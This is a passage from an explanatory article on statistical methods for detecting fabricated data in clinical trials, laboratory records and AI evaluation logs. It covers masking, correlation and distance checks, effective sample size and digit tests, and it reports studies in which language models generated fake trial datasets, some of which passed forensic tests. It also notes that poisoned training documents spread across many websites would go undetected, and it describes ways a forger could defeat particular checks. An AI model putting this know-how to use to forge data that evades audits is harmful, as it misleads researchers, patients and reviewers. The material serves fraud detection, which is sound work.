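| 10% | 31% | 70% | over 99% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |

Desmet and colleagues simulated trials with 200 centres of 50 patients each, in which 1, 4 or 20 centres were atypical, and the results agreed well with the formulas.

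The false-alarm rate never exceeds 5%, and it falls as the affected share grows, because affected sources widen the apparent spread, which makes the test less likely to flag any source. Counting flags can therefore mislead an analyst. With 30% of sources affected and a ratio of 4, the test flags about 3% of all sources, which is fewer than it would flag in a dataset with no fabrication.

### Masking

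In the bottom row of the table, sensitivity falls as the shift grows. Statisticians call this masking, which happens when the affected data move the reference so far that they no longer look unusual.

The formulas give the affected share at which masking takes over. When s is very large, the 1 under the square root no longer matters, and R is close to s√(w(1 − w)). The test then flags the affected sources only if

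s(1 − w) > zs√(w(1 − w))

The shift s cancels out. Squaring both sides and rearranging leaves

w < 1/(1 + z²)

At the 5% level, the limit on the share of affected sources is 1/(1 + 1.96²), or 20.65%. As the shift grows, sensitivity approaches 100% if the share is below this limit and zero if it is above. Tightening the threshold to avoid false alarms among many sources lowers the limit, to about 13% at the 1% level and 8.5% at the 0.1% level. Even below the limit, sensitivity can still be low for shifts of ordinary size. With 20% of sources affected and a ratio of 4, the test misses more than two-thirds of them.

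Large distortions can also hide smaller ones. In another simulation by Desmet and colleagues, 4 of 200 centres were atypical. When all four were off by 1 unit, the test detected each of them about 14% of the time. When two were off by 1 unit and the other two by 6 in the same direction, it always detected the large shifts but detected the small ones only 8% of the time. An analyst who has confirmed a bad source should therefore remove it and run the test again.

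One remedy for masking is to estimate the mean and spread with the median and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). Extreme sources have little influence on these, because a source counts the same whether it lies slightly or far above the median. If 30% of the sources in a large dataset were shifted by six standard deviations, the standard test would catch about 6% of the shifted sources, and a test based on medians would catch about 97%.

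Desmet and colleagues tried two such robust methods on simulated sets of 100 observations. When 30% of the observations were affected, both methods were far more sensitive than the standard test. When 2% were affected, they gained almost no sensitivity and raised considerably more false alarms. False alarms rose partly because a few affected sources make the standard test more lenient, and a robust estimate removes that leniency. A robust estimate also makes less use of the genuine data, so in a small sample it is less precise and sometimes puts the cut-off too close to the mean. Desmet and colleagues kept the standard test because they expected few bad centres. They also tried excluding each observation from the reference it was compared with, but this did not improve performance.

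An analyst who has no idea what share of the sources is affected can run both the robust and non-robust versions. If the robust version flags many more sources, masking may be the reason.

### Comparing sources and testing pooled data

A small affected share makes fabricated or manipulated data easier to detect by comparing sources but harder to detect with a pooled test. A pooled test treats all records as one sample and compares them with an outside expectation, such as a known average.

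If 100 sources have 100 records each and someone shifts 100 of the 10,000 records by one standard deviation, the overall average moves by 0.01. Its standard error is also 0.01 (1/√10,000), so the pooled test gives a z-score of 1 and a p-value of 0.32. The table compares this with two other possibilities. Its comparison of sources uses the natural spread between sources from the earlier example, a standard deviation of 0.3.

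| False data | Pooled test | Comparison of sources |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 records of one source, shifted by 1 | z = 1 | z = 3.2 for that source |
| One record in each of the 100 sources, shifted by 1 | z = 1 | No difference, since every average rises by 0.01 |
| All 10,000 records, shifted by 0.1 | z = 10 | No difference, since every average rises by 0.1 |

The pooled scores assume independent records, and natural differences between sources would reduce them, because correlated records have a smaller effective sample size.

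The formula gives the comparison of sources a sensitivity of about 86% when all 100 false records come from one source. Neither test can detect the same records if they are scattered across many sources. A few poisoned documents that enter a training corpus through many different websites would also go undetected. Finding such records or documents requires checking each one individually or having evidence of where it came from.

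When every source is affected, only the pooled test can work. De Viron and colleagues give the example of centres that all misunderstand the protocol in the same way, or all use equipment with the same fault. To use the pooled test, the analyst must know what genuine data would look like, but the average of a new measurement in a new group of patients is seldom known in advance.

Common knowledge is sometimes enough to detect fabrication when there is no other source for comparison. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024) re-examines a retracted paper on customers of a car insurer. The paper had claimed that people reported driving more miles if they saw a statement about honesty before giving their mileage rather than after. The data were in a single file, with no second insurer for comparison. But the yearly mileages for each car were spread almost perfectly evenly between 0 and 50,000,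 with none above that. Real drivers are much more likely to have moderate mileages than very high ones, and no rule limits them to 50,000. The false values seem to have filled the whole column, so the pattern was clear in the pooled data.

### Small sources and small numbers of sources

A source with few records is harder to judge, because its average varies more by chance. Suppose 1% of the centres in the trial with the height measurements recorded heights that were 10 cm off on average. With 5 patients per centre, the formula gives a sensitivity of 42%. Sensitivity rises to 65% with 20 patients per centre and 75% with 100, but natural differences between centres keep it from exceeding 77%, however many patients there are.

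Desmet and colleagues point out that making the test more sensitive to small centres also means accepting more false alarms. They suggest running it repeatedly as patients accumulate. This helps little in a trial with mainly small centres, because many of them may never enrol enough patients.

The number of sources also matters. If one of four sources is bad, the affected share is 25%, which is above the masking limit at the 5% level, so the test cannot detect that source however false its data are. With one bad source in five, the share is 20%, just below the limit. De Viron and colleagues therefore advise using their method only in trials with at least five sites, and Wang and colleagues say it works best with at least ten.

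A minimum of five sources looks too low. The formula for the limit holds only if the software divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of sources, k. The usual estimate of a standard deviation divides by k − 1 instead, and the largest z-score any source can reach is then (k − 1)/√k. For five sources that is 1.79, which is too low to flag a source at the 5% level. The minimum is six sources at that level and nine at the 1% level. Even with ten sources, only one can be bad, since two would already make up 20%. An AI evaluation with three evaluators would be below all these minimums.

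### Simulations on a Japanese cancer trial

The formulas concern the average of one variable. Trotta, Kabeya and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of atypical data in multicenter clinical trials using unsupervised statistical monitoring*, tested the complete procedure in the blinded study mentioned earlier. They used data from a gastric cancer trial with 1,495 patients at 232 hospitals. Researchers at the University of Tokyo altered the data, varying the percentage of centres affected, the percentage of patients within each affected centre, and the number and type of variables. A team at CluePoints then looked for the altered centres using the Data Inconsistency Score, the corrected p-values, or both.

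Sensitivity rose with the percentage of patients and the number of variables altered. All three rules performed best when only one or a few centres were affected, as the formulas would suggest. Trotta (2020), in *Harnessing CSM to Drive Risk-Based Quality Management*, a summary for the company, reports that no rule could detect changes to a single categorical variable, however many patients or centres were affected. The rules did detect changes to a single continuous variable when most patients at one centre were affected, particularly if the centre had measured the variable repeatedly. Trotta warns that this difference depends partly on how large the researchers made the changes.

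Trotta finds it reassuring that the worst fabrication is generally the easiest to detect. That is reasonable for a centre that invents whole patients, but less so for one that changes a single yes-or-no answer to make patients eligible, because every rule missed this kind of alteration. The hospitals in this trial also averaged only about six patients each, and Trotta acknowledges that problems in small centres may go unnoticed.

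A computer produced the altered data, so the simulations are weak evidence of how well the software would detect values that a person had made up. Their advantage is that they started from a real trial, with uneven centre sizes and real relations between variables. Site audits prompted by the company's earlier check of the unaltered data had confirmed only minor problems, so it was reasonable to treat the other hospitals' data as genuine.

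### Four methods on the same simulated trials

Niangoran, Journot and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of four centralized statistical monitoring methods for early detection*, compared the mixed-effects test with three alternatives:

- The Student method is an ordinary t-test between one centre and all the others together. It makes no allowance for natural differences between centres.
- The Hatayama method fits a mixture of three normal distributions to the patients' values and takes the largest as the normal state of affairs. It flags a centre whose average falls outside the range that this distribution predicts.
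- The Desmet method is the mixed-effects test.
- The Distance method, which Niangoran and colleagues propose themselves, measures how far a centre's individual values lie from the overall mean. It squares and averages these distances, divides the result by the overall variance, and flags the centre if the ratio is too large.

In the basic scenario, a trial had ten centres with 50 patients each, and one centre was atypical. The genuine mean was 10, and the atypical centre's mean was higher by a given percentage. Each simulation ran 1,000 times.

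| Method | Sensitivity at 10% deviation | at 20% | at 30% | at 40% | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 69% | 90% | 98% | 100% | at most 45% |
| Hatayama | 61% | 73% | 87% | 97% | at most 45% |
| Distance | 24% | 52% | 83% | 97% | over 90% |
| Desmet | 7% | 26% | 54% | 81% | over 90% |

At a specificity of 45%, a method flags about five of the nine genuine centres, so Niangoran and colleagues rule out the Student and Hatayama methods for practical use. The Student method mostly flagged natural differences between centres. In this simulation, those differences had a standard deviation of 1, more than three times the standard error of a centre's average.

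A percentage of the mean is a poor measure of how easy a deviation is to detect. Niangoran and colleagues conclude that the Desmet and Distance methods are insensitive to deviations below 50%, and they doubt that any measurement error could make a centre's average weight 50% too high. In their simulation, 10% of the mean was about one standard deviation of a genuine centre's average. For body temperature, 10% would be nearly 4 °C, which any of the four methods should detect. Niangoran and colleagues report similar results for means up to 10,000, which seems possible only if the simulated spread grew with the mean.

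For deviations of 10 to 30%, adding patients did little to improve the Desmet method's sensitivity. Adding centres helped more, but sensitivity never exceeded 75%. An atypical centre was harder to detect when one or two others were also atypical, especially in trials with few centres, as expected from masking.

The Distance method looks like the best compromise in the table when centres are small, but it flags only large ratios, a weakness that this comparison could not reveal. A centre whose invented values have the right average but vary too little would get a small ratio and not be flagged, even though this pattern is one of the most commonly expected in fabricated data.

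Niangoran and colleagues also suggest screening with a sensitive method and confirming with a specific one. This reduces false alarms, but it misses every centre that the specific method would miss on its own.

### Fabrications invented by clinicians

Knepper and colleagues tested data made up by people instead of shifts generated by computer. They started from a chronic lung disease trial with 1,554 patients at 178 sites. Clinicians who specialised in the disease made up data for 43 patients at seven sites. A team of statisticians, clinicians and monitors then examined spreads, correlations, repeated values, digits and visit dates, and devised a rule for flagging sites. They applied the rule to four versions of the dataset, representing trials of different sizes.

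| Version | Sites flagged | Fabricated sites found (of 7) | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 6 | 13% |
| 1A | 28 | 5 | 18% |
| 2 | 19 | 5 | 26% |
| 2A | 11 | 3 | 27% |

The team found more of the fabricated sites when it flagged more sites, but in every version most flags were wrong. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because the team wrote its rule after seeing how the tests behaved on this dataset. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* lists the results beside those of other studies, including a smaller experiment by O'Kelly that also used data fabricated by physicians. In that experiment, the method caught one of three fabricated sites and flagged one of 19 genuine ones.

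### How often a flag is correct

When the share of correct flags is low, it is mostly because few sources are fabricated. Suppose one of 60 sources is fabricated, as in ESPS2, and the check has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93%. On average, it will produce 0.8 correct flags and about 4.1 false ones (59 × 0.07). About one flag in six is then correct, close to the one in five in ESPS2.

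Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, since only about one flag in five would be correct. Raising the specificity to 99% would help much more, making more than half of the flags correct.

This calculation assumes that the trial contains a fabricated source. If only one trial in 20 does, the same check applied to all 20 would produce an average of about 84 false alarms and 0.8 correct flags, so fewer than 1% of flags would point to fabrication. Nobody knows the real proportion, but de Viron and colleagues describe overt fraud as rare in their experience, whereas errors from sloppiness or poor training are common. CluePoints reports in *Detecting Fraud in Clinical Trials Using Statistical Data Monitoring* (Applied Clinical Trials) that its software has produced nearly 30,000 risk signals on continuous variables in 786 studies. If overt fraud is as rare as the company's researchers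 believe, very few of these signals can have resulted from it.

A high share of correct flags can be just as misleading if problems are common everywhere. *Dynamic methods* cites a study by Stenning and colleagues in which monitors visited 42 sites that central checks had flagged and 42 that they had not. The monitors found at least one serious problem at 37 of the flagged sites, so 88% of the flags were correct. But they also found one at 34 of the unflagged sites, so the flags were very little help in choosing which sites to visit. The problems were breaches of trial procedure of all kinds, many involving patient consent, rather than false data specifically.

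To evaluate a method properly, researchers have to check both flagged and unflagged sites for real problems. *Dynamic methods* found 21 evaluations, nine of which gave no information on whether the flagged sites had real problems. The review, published in 2021, concluded that no method had yet proved reliable enough for wider adoption.

### How forensic statisticians weigh the evidence

A flag can be useful even when it is probably wrong. In the example with 60 sources, a fabricated source is 0.80/0.07, or about 11, times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one. Before the check, the odds that a source is fabricated are 1 to 59. A flag multiplies those odds by 11, to about 1 to 5, which is enough to justify a phone call or a visit but far too little for an accusation. A second flag from a check of the same quality would raise the odds to about 2 to 1, provided that the two checks' errors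 were independent, which they would not be if both checks tested the same blood pressures.

Forensic statisticians rarely have a reliable error rate to put into such a calculation, so they rely more on plausibility and outside records. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* describes their work in three steps. They check whether the raw data are correct, then whether the analysis file follows from the raw data, and finally whether the analysis was appropriate. The best evidence that the raw data are correct is an independent source, such as a laboratory notebook or machine output. Without one, they can only judge whether the data are consistent and believable.

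The insurance file did reasonably well on the later steps. Its calculated columns followed correctly from the raw ones, and the paper's statistical test was acceptable, though less complete than it should have been. But the raw mileages were implausible because they were spread so evenly. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* treats this as enough for a statistician to report that the data are very likely fabricated, even without knowing how it was done. It is often impossible to reconstruct how data were fabricated, and a convincing story about it can distract from the main finding.

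The statistician's report should separate observations, such as that the mileages are spread evenly from 0 to 50,000, from interpretations, such as that someone generated them by computer. The misconduct investigators then decide whether the discrepancy was deliberate.

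## Relations between variables and repeated measurements

In the insurance file, one column was enough to show that the data were false. If a more careful forger made every column plausible, an analyst would have to check how the columns relate to each other and how measurements of the same person relate over time.

### Correct averages, wrong correlations

Randomly shuffling the weights among the people in a genuine table of heights and weights leaves the average weight, spread, range and final digits unchanged, but tall people are no longer heavier than short ones. The correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, falls to about 0. Someone who invents a table one column at a time gets much the same result. Someone who invents it one person at a time may instead exaggerate the relation by giving every tall person a high weight.

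Researchers in Iran asked 34 faculty members at two medical schools, none of them statisticians or epidemiologists, to make up data as if they were committing fraud. Each saw summary figures for 65 female students, whose heights and weights had a correlation of 0.43, and invented values for 40 more. The correlation in the invented datasets ranged from −0.10 to nearly 1. It was above 0.70 in 18 of the 34 datasets and at least 0.90 in ten.

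The same people invented gestational ages and birth weights for 40 newborn boys. The two variables were almost uncorrelated (0.03) in the real records of 637 boys, all born at 38 weeks or later. But 22 of the 34 invented datasets had a correlation significantly different from zero, positive in 20 of them. As a check for fabrication, this test would have had a sensitivity of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, the share of random samples of 40 real records that had a significant correlation.

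Volunteers who fill in a form for a colleague differ somewhat from forgers, who have more time and more to lose. People also do not always exaggerate. In a third exercise, 17 nursing teachers invented scores for two groups of students after seeing how far apart the real groups were, and many of them made the difference too small. An analyst should therefore look for relations that are too weak as well as too strong.

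### Comparing a source's correlations with the others'

Correlations are awkward to compare directly because their chance variation shrinks as they approach 1. The usual solution is Fisher's transformation,

f(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For normally distributed data, f(r) has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of patients, whatever the true correlation. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.43 across a trial, and one site with 40 patients has a correlation of 0.80. The transformed values are 0.46 and 1.10, and the standard error is 0.16, so the site is 3.9 standard errors from the rest. With only 10 patients, the same correlation would be 1.7 standard errors away, which is not enough to flag the site at the 5% level.

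With 40 patients, the test flags any correlation above about 0.65 or below about 0.14. It would have detected at least the 18 invented datasets with correlations above 0.70, a sensitivity of at least 53% for the Iranian fabrications. In a real trial, correlations also differ somewhat between honest sites, for example because one site treats a narrower range of patients. The analyst can allow for this by adding the natural variance between sites to 1/(n − 3), as the mixed-effects model does for averages.

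A correlation matrix lists the correlations of all pairs of variables. To compare a whole matrix, an analyst can convert each pair's correlation into a z-score as above and sum the squared z-scores. The sum would follow a standard chi-square distribution if the pairs were independent, but they are not, because one badly invented variable distorts every correlation that involves it. Comparing the sum with the sums for the other sites, or estimating its chance variation by resampling, is safer than relying on that distribution.

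When a dataset has no other sources to compare it with, investigators can compare it with published studies. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of forensic methods in psychology, describes an experiment in which participants invented data for a Stroop task. In this task, people name the ink colour of printed words and usually slow down when the word names a different colour. The researchers took real data from a large replication project, computed the correlations of four pairs of variables and fitted a distribution to them. They then tested whether the correlations in each invented dataset were consistent with that distribution. The approach needs enough comparable studies, and an honest study of unusual people could fail the test.

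O'Kelly (2004), in *Using statistical techniques to detect fraud*, used such checks in the small experiment mentioned earlier. The fabricated data were scores on a depression scale for three invented sites, planted among data from 18 genuine sites (the review cited earlier gives 19). The statistician searched for unusual means and correlations without knowing which sites were fabricated or how many there were, and caught one of the three but wrongly flagged one genuine site. With only three fabricated sites, the result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere between about 1% and 91%. The experiment does show that people with medical knowledge can invent scores that pass these checks, at least on a single scale, where a forger has few relations to get right.

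### Records too far from the centre, or too near it

Correlations describe a whole site. To judge a single patient, an analyst can measure how far the patient's values lie from the average of all patients, taking the relations between variables into account. Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance. For two variables with correlation r, if a patient lies a standard deviations from the mean on one and b on the other, the squared distance is

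D² = (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²)

If height and weight have a correlation of 0.43, a woman who is 1.8 standard deviations above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4.5, and about 10% of people would be at least that far out. A woman who is equally tall but 1.8 standard deviations lighter than average has a squared distance of 11.4, and only about 0.3% of people would be at least that far out. Neither woman's height or weight is remarkable on its own, so checking one variable at a time would flag neither of them.

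Distance checks can also find patients whose values are too close to average. If a patient is half a standard deviation from the mean on each of 20 unrelated variables, the squared distance is 20 × 0.25 = 5. The average for real patients is 20, and only about 3 in 10,000 would be at 5 or below. Hardly anyone is close to average on every variable, but a forger who keeps choosing safe values creates patients who are. A trial with 7,000 patients should still contain about two of them by chance, so the finding is persuasive only when several come from the same site.

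Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, planted fake patients with values close to the average of all patients in a real trial. Their program detected two of the fakes at one centre. It missed several others, either because the data did not follow the distribution the program assumed or because a centre contained too few fakes. The misses are more informative than the detections, because the researchers gave the fakes the feature the program looks for.

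The general formula for the distance also cannot be used when there are more variables than records, because it needs the inverse of the estimated correlation matrix, which then does not exist. Analysts of such data often use principal component analysis instead and look for records that lie far from the rest in a plot. In *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, which used gene measurements from tumours, only the crudest of the three kinds of fake sample described earlier, the random numbers, lay far from the real samples. The column-by-column copies and the re-estimated samples lay among the real ones, and the re-estimated samples included a few believable outliers.

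Another method measures the distances between records instead of each record's distance from the centre. A forger who copies one real patient many times and changes each number slightly produces a tight cluster, which may lie anywhere in the data. Wu and Carlsson used cluster analysis to search for fabricated data, and *Dynamic methods* lists their paper among seven reports that concentrate on fraud or misconduct. According to the review, researchers typically tested monitoring methods on trials without known integrity problems. Such tests cannot show how often a method finds a forgery. Genuine data can also contain clusters, for instance when a clinic enrols several members of one family.

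### Values that repeat too well

A forger must also reproduce how a patient's measurements vary from visit to visit. Someone inventing the next value can see the last one, and may copy it or change it by a few points. The resulting series varies too little, as it did at the fraudulent centre in ESPS2.

Each patient's repeated measurements provide evidence about the variation within patients, however much patients differ from each other. If a site has 100 patients with 8 visits each, every patient supplies 7 independent comparisons, and the total of 700 is enough to estimate the standard deviation within patients to about 3%. If that standard deviation is normally 8 points for blood pressure but only 7 at this site, the site's figure is nearly five standard errors below normal. Honest sites can differ by this much too, since some devices average several readings and some nurses round to the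 nearest ten, so the site's figure still has to be compared with the variation between sites.

Pitt and Hill (2013), in *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, examined experiments on irradiated hamster cells in which researchers counted the surviving colonies in three dishes for each treatment. Only the average of the three counts mattered. The easiest way to fake a desired average is to use it as one count, then add a number to it for the second and subtract a similar number for the third. One row in the notebook of the specialist they investigated contains the counts 93, 100 and 86, which have a mean of exactly 93.

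A single such triple proves nothing, so Pitt and Hill calculated how often they should occur by chance. They treated the three counts as independent draws from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. The probability that a triple contains its own rounded mean is highest, at about 0.40, when the expected count is 3. It falls to 0.26 at an expected count of 20 and below 0.14 at 100, because the counts within a triple spread further apart as the expected count grows. Pitt and Hill used each triple's mean as its expected count, looked up the probability and added up the probabilities to get the expected number of such triples. They did the same for triplicate cell counts from an electronic counter.

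| Counts | Triples | Containing their own mean | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, colonies | 1,343 | 690 | 220.3 |
| Nine colleagues, colonies | 572 | 109 | 107.8 |
| Specialist, electronic counter | 1,716 | 173 | 97.7 |
| Nine colleagues, electronic counter | 929 | 36 | 39.9 |
| Three outside laboratories, both kinds | 266 | 4 | 16.1 |

The specialist's colony counts include more triples that contain their own rounded mean than expected, by 35 standard deviations. Even if every triple had a probability of 0.42 of containing its mean, which is above the highest possible value, 690 or more such triples would occur in fewer than one in 100 billion datasets. Pitt and Hill noticed the pattern before they devised the test, which makes any p-value somewhat too small, but not nearly enough to change the conclusion. The counts from the specialist's colleagues are a good control because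 they followed similar procedures with the same equipment.

The outside laboratories' counts fit the model less well, with 4 such triples where it predicts 16. This would happen if real counts varied more than a Poisson distribution allows, as they might when someone divides the cells unevenly. Extra variation makes the test too lenient, so this variation cannot explain the specialist's excess. However, the test cannot show whether the counts were invented or selected, because repeating a dish whenever it disagreed with the other two would also bring the counts closer together.

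Pitt and Hill also suggest a test for forgers who avoid writing down the exact mean. The test divides the difference between the middle and lowest counts by the difference between the highest and lowest. A ratio near 0.5 means the middle count is about halfway between the other two. For genuine Poisson counts, the ratio falls between 0.4 and 0.6 at most 26% of the time.

### How much a repeated measurement is worth

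For comparing averages between sites, by contrast, repeated measurements carry less information than their number suggests. Someone whose blood pressure was high in March will probably have high blood pressure in April, so the second reading partly repeats the first. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would determine the average equally well:

effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

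Here n is the total number of records, m is the number per patient, and the correlation is that between two measurements of the same patient. With 100 patients, 8 visits each and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 800/6.6, or about 121. Doubling the visits to 16 raises it only to 123, and no number of visits can take it above 125. Adding 100 more patients would double it. (The formula assumes that any two visits are equally similar, although in practice visits close together are usually more alike.)

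Treating the 800 records as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √6.6, or about 2.6. The table shows the effect on a test at the 5% level when one site's average is off by 0.15 standard deviations. The table leaves out natural differences between sites to keep the numbers simple.

| | Treating visits as independent | Allowing for the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Observations assumed | 800 | 121 |
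| z-score of a site off by 0.15 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Sensitivity that the calculation promises | 99% | 38% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 45% | 5% |

A test that ignores the correlation flags almost half of the genuine sites. It would also flag 82% of sites that are off by 0.15, because its threshold is so low that it flags many sites of every kind. Allowing for the correlation makes that detection rate much lower, but most of the drop does not reflect a reduced ability to distinguish these sites from genuine ones.

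The analyst corrects the mixed-effects model by adding a patient effect between the source effect and the residual, so that differences between patients no longer count as new information at every visit. If all patients have the same number of visits, the analyst can instead average each patient's visits and analyse the 100 averages, which is simpler and works equally well.

### Repeated runs on the same test item

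The same formula applies to AI evaluations, with test items in place of patients and runs in place of visits. A model fails some hard items nearly every time, so more runs on the same items add less information than new items would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore advises averaging the scores for each question and computing the standard error from those averages. Pooling all the answers as if they were independent gives the wrong standard error.

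Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Differences between questions then account for a third of the total variance, so the correlation between two runs on the same question is 1/3. Four runs on each of 500 questions count as 2,000/(1 + 3 × 1/3), or 1,000 independent answers. With unlimited runs, the same 500 questions would count as 1,500 independent answers.

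Questions can also be correlated with each other. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, contains the same problems in many languages, and DROP has many questions about each text. For Anthropic models, Miller found that standard errors that account for this grouping were 1.9 times as large as naive ones on MGSM and 3 times as large on DROP. Miller measured the threefold figure for groups of related questions, though *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, cites it as an effect of sampling the same item repeatedly. For repeated runs, the factor depends on the number of runs and how strongly they agree.

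*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured this agreement for AI agents, which are models that search the web and use other tools over several steps. Most of the agents were run 64 times on each question. The correlation between runs ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents. On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5 with search was right 44.2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.63. At that correlation, its 1,664 runs have an effective sample size of 41.

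One of the paper's formulas treats every run as independent, and would give this score a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. The standard error is 7.8 points when calculated with the effective sample size, and another of the paper's formulas, which separates the variance between questions from the variance between runs, leads to the same figure. An auditor who used the smaller figure to compare GPT-5's scores on two different sets of 26 questions would constantly raise false alarms.

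The larger figure would be too conservative for two evaluators who ran the same model on the same questions. Question difficulty then affects both scores equally and cancels out of the difference, leaving only the variation between runs. In the GPT-5 example, the remaining standard error is about 0.7 points for each evaluator and 1.0 for the difference. If one evaluator reported a score 3 points higher than the other's after 64 runs per question, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but a different time limit or search tool could easily explain the gap.

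The correlation between runs can expose a fabricated log. A forger who knows only that a model scores 44% might mark each answer correct with probability 0.44, independently of the question. The average would be right, but the correlation between runs would be near 0 instead of 0.63.

### Datasets invented by language models

Language models can now produce a whole spreadsheet in minutes. In 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare had OpenAI's GPT-4 invent data for a trial of two operations for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. They told it which operation should come out better, and it produced data to match. Hanson reports in *AI’s data fakery is ‘scary’, but the problem is already huge* that Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu examined the dataset for *Nature*. They found patients whose names did not match their sex, and no correlation between patients' vision before and after the operation.

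The missing correlation resembles the shuffled table described earlier, in which each column is plausible but the columns are no longer related. But *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, another analysis of the same data, disputes that a strong correlation should exist. A transplant replaces damaged tissue, so vision afterwards might depend only weakly on vision before. Records of real operations would settle the question, and the paper notes that such data would have helped. It found the correlations unremarkable overall and based its verdict on other flaws: no values were missing, some operations were dated at weekends, far too many patients were 17 years old, and visual acuity took only five different values.

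Taloni told Hanson that the prompt had been simple and that a forger could fix each problem with further prompts. Wilkinson was less worried, because every model-made dataset he had checked was poor and he thought the unskilled people behind most fraud would not know what to ask for.

Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, tested this with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. In November 2024 they used it to generate 12 datasets for three fictional eye trials and ran 304 forensic tests on them. Signs of fabrication appeared in 103 tests (34%), including 12 cases of very weak correlations (below 0.1) between study variables. They then built a custom version of the model with detailed instructions for avoiding such flaws and generated 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found signs of fabrication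 in these, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. If each test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, genuine data would have produced about 15 such findings.

The improvement came from people who knew the tests, which supports Wilkinson's point about skill. But they wrote their knowledge down as instructions, which anyone who obtained them could use without understanding the statistics. The other eight datasets still had suspicious distributions or other problems, so this model was far from reliable at forgery even with the instructions, though newer models may do better.

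More recent work also shows that matching averages prove little. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, gave three language models summary figures for 12 variables from real hip-fracture patients, and each model invented 1,000 records. In two of the datasets, the averages differed from their targets by a mean of only 0.16 and 0.03 standard deviations. The models had received those targets, so this mostly shows that they followed instructions. Correlations are a better test because the models were not given them.

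*Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data* (2026) used a model designed to generate images to produce tables of data. The tables passed the usual statistical audits but reliably failed checks on whether the values within a row made sense together. The paper predicts that such tables would also pass the checks used as evidence of alleged manipulation in a well-known behavioural research case. This is plausible because those checks looked for traces of manual editing, such as ID numbers out of sequence, which a model that generates the whole table need not leave.

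Fabricated data can also fit a known relation too closely. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, had a language model write a script to generate measurements from an electrical circuit and compared the output with a real experiment. In the generated data, voltage, current and resistance satisfied Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, no more than a computer's rounding error. In the real data, the typical discrepancy was about 0.006 ohms, because each instrument adds its own noise. Exact agreement is suspicious only if someone claims to have measured all three quantities, since an honest researcher may calculate resistance from the other two.

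Giving the model the full experimental procedure did not help. All the voltages it then generated were below 0.3 volts, so they missed the range in which the real circuit departs from Ohm's law. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generate valid data for experiments beyond their training, but this is a broad conclusion to draw from one circuit. A forger could fix at least the excessive agreement with a line or two of code that adds separate random noise to each column.

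## Digits, duplicates and impossible summary figures

Most of the checks described so far compare a source with other sources or with known relations between variables. A reader of a published paper may have only a table of averages and nothing to compare it with. The reader can still detect some false figures because they are arithmetically impossible or would hardly ever occur by chance. An analyst with the individual records can also examine their digits and search for duplicates.

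### First and last digits

When a scale shows a person's weight as 71.3 kg, the final 3 is close to random. In a large group of adults, each of the ten digits should come last about 10% of the time. Someone who invents weights may favour certain digits, or avoid 0 and 5 because round numbers look made up. A chi-square test compares the observed count of each digit, O, with the expected count, E:

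χ² = sum of (O − E)²/E

Suppose that of 200 invented weights, only 8 end in 0 and 8 end in 5, while every other final digit occurs 23 times. If all final digits were equally likely, the expected count for each would be 20, which gives a χ² of 18.0 and a p-value of about 0.035. By a common rule of thumb, this final-digit test needs at least 50 values. Mosimann and Ratnaparkhi developed the test during a decade-long dispute over the data of the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, whom an appeals panel eventually cleared.

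Last digits are evenly distributed only if the values spread widely compared with the last decimal place. Body temperatures recorded to a tenth of a degree don't spread widely enough, because many lie just below 37 °C. Honest rounding also makes last digits uneven, as when a nurse reads blood pressure from a dial and writes down the nearest ten.

Benford's law concerns the first digit. In some kinds of data, the probability that a number starts with the digit d is

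P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of numbers, 2 in 17.6% and 9 in 4.6%. Steady growth can produce this pattern. A town that grows by 2% a year takes about 35 years to get from 10,000 to 20,000 people, but only about 5 years to get from 90,000 to 100,000, so its population starts with a 1 for much longer than with a 9.

*Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) lists several strict conditions for using Benford's law. The data must have a true zero, span about five orders of magnitude, contain little rounding and not follow a normal distribution, and the test needs at least 250 values to be reliable. Adult heights in centimetres, which nearly all start with 1, and accuracy scores between 0 and 100% both cover too narrow a range. The number of words in a model's answers might come closer to the required range.

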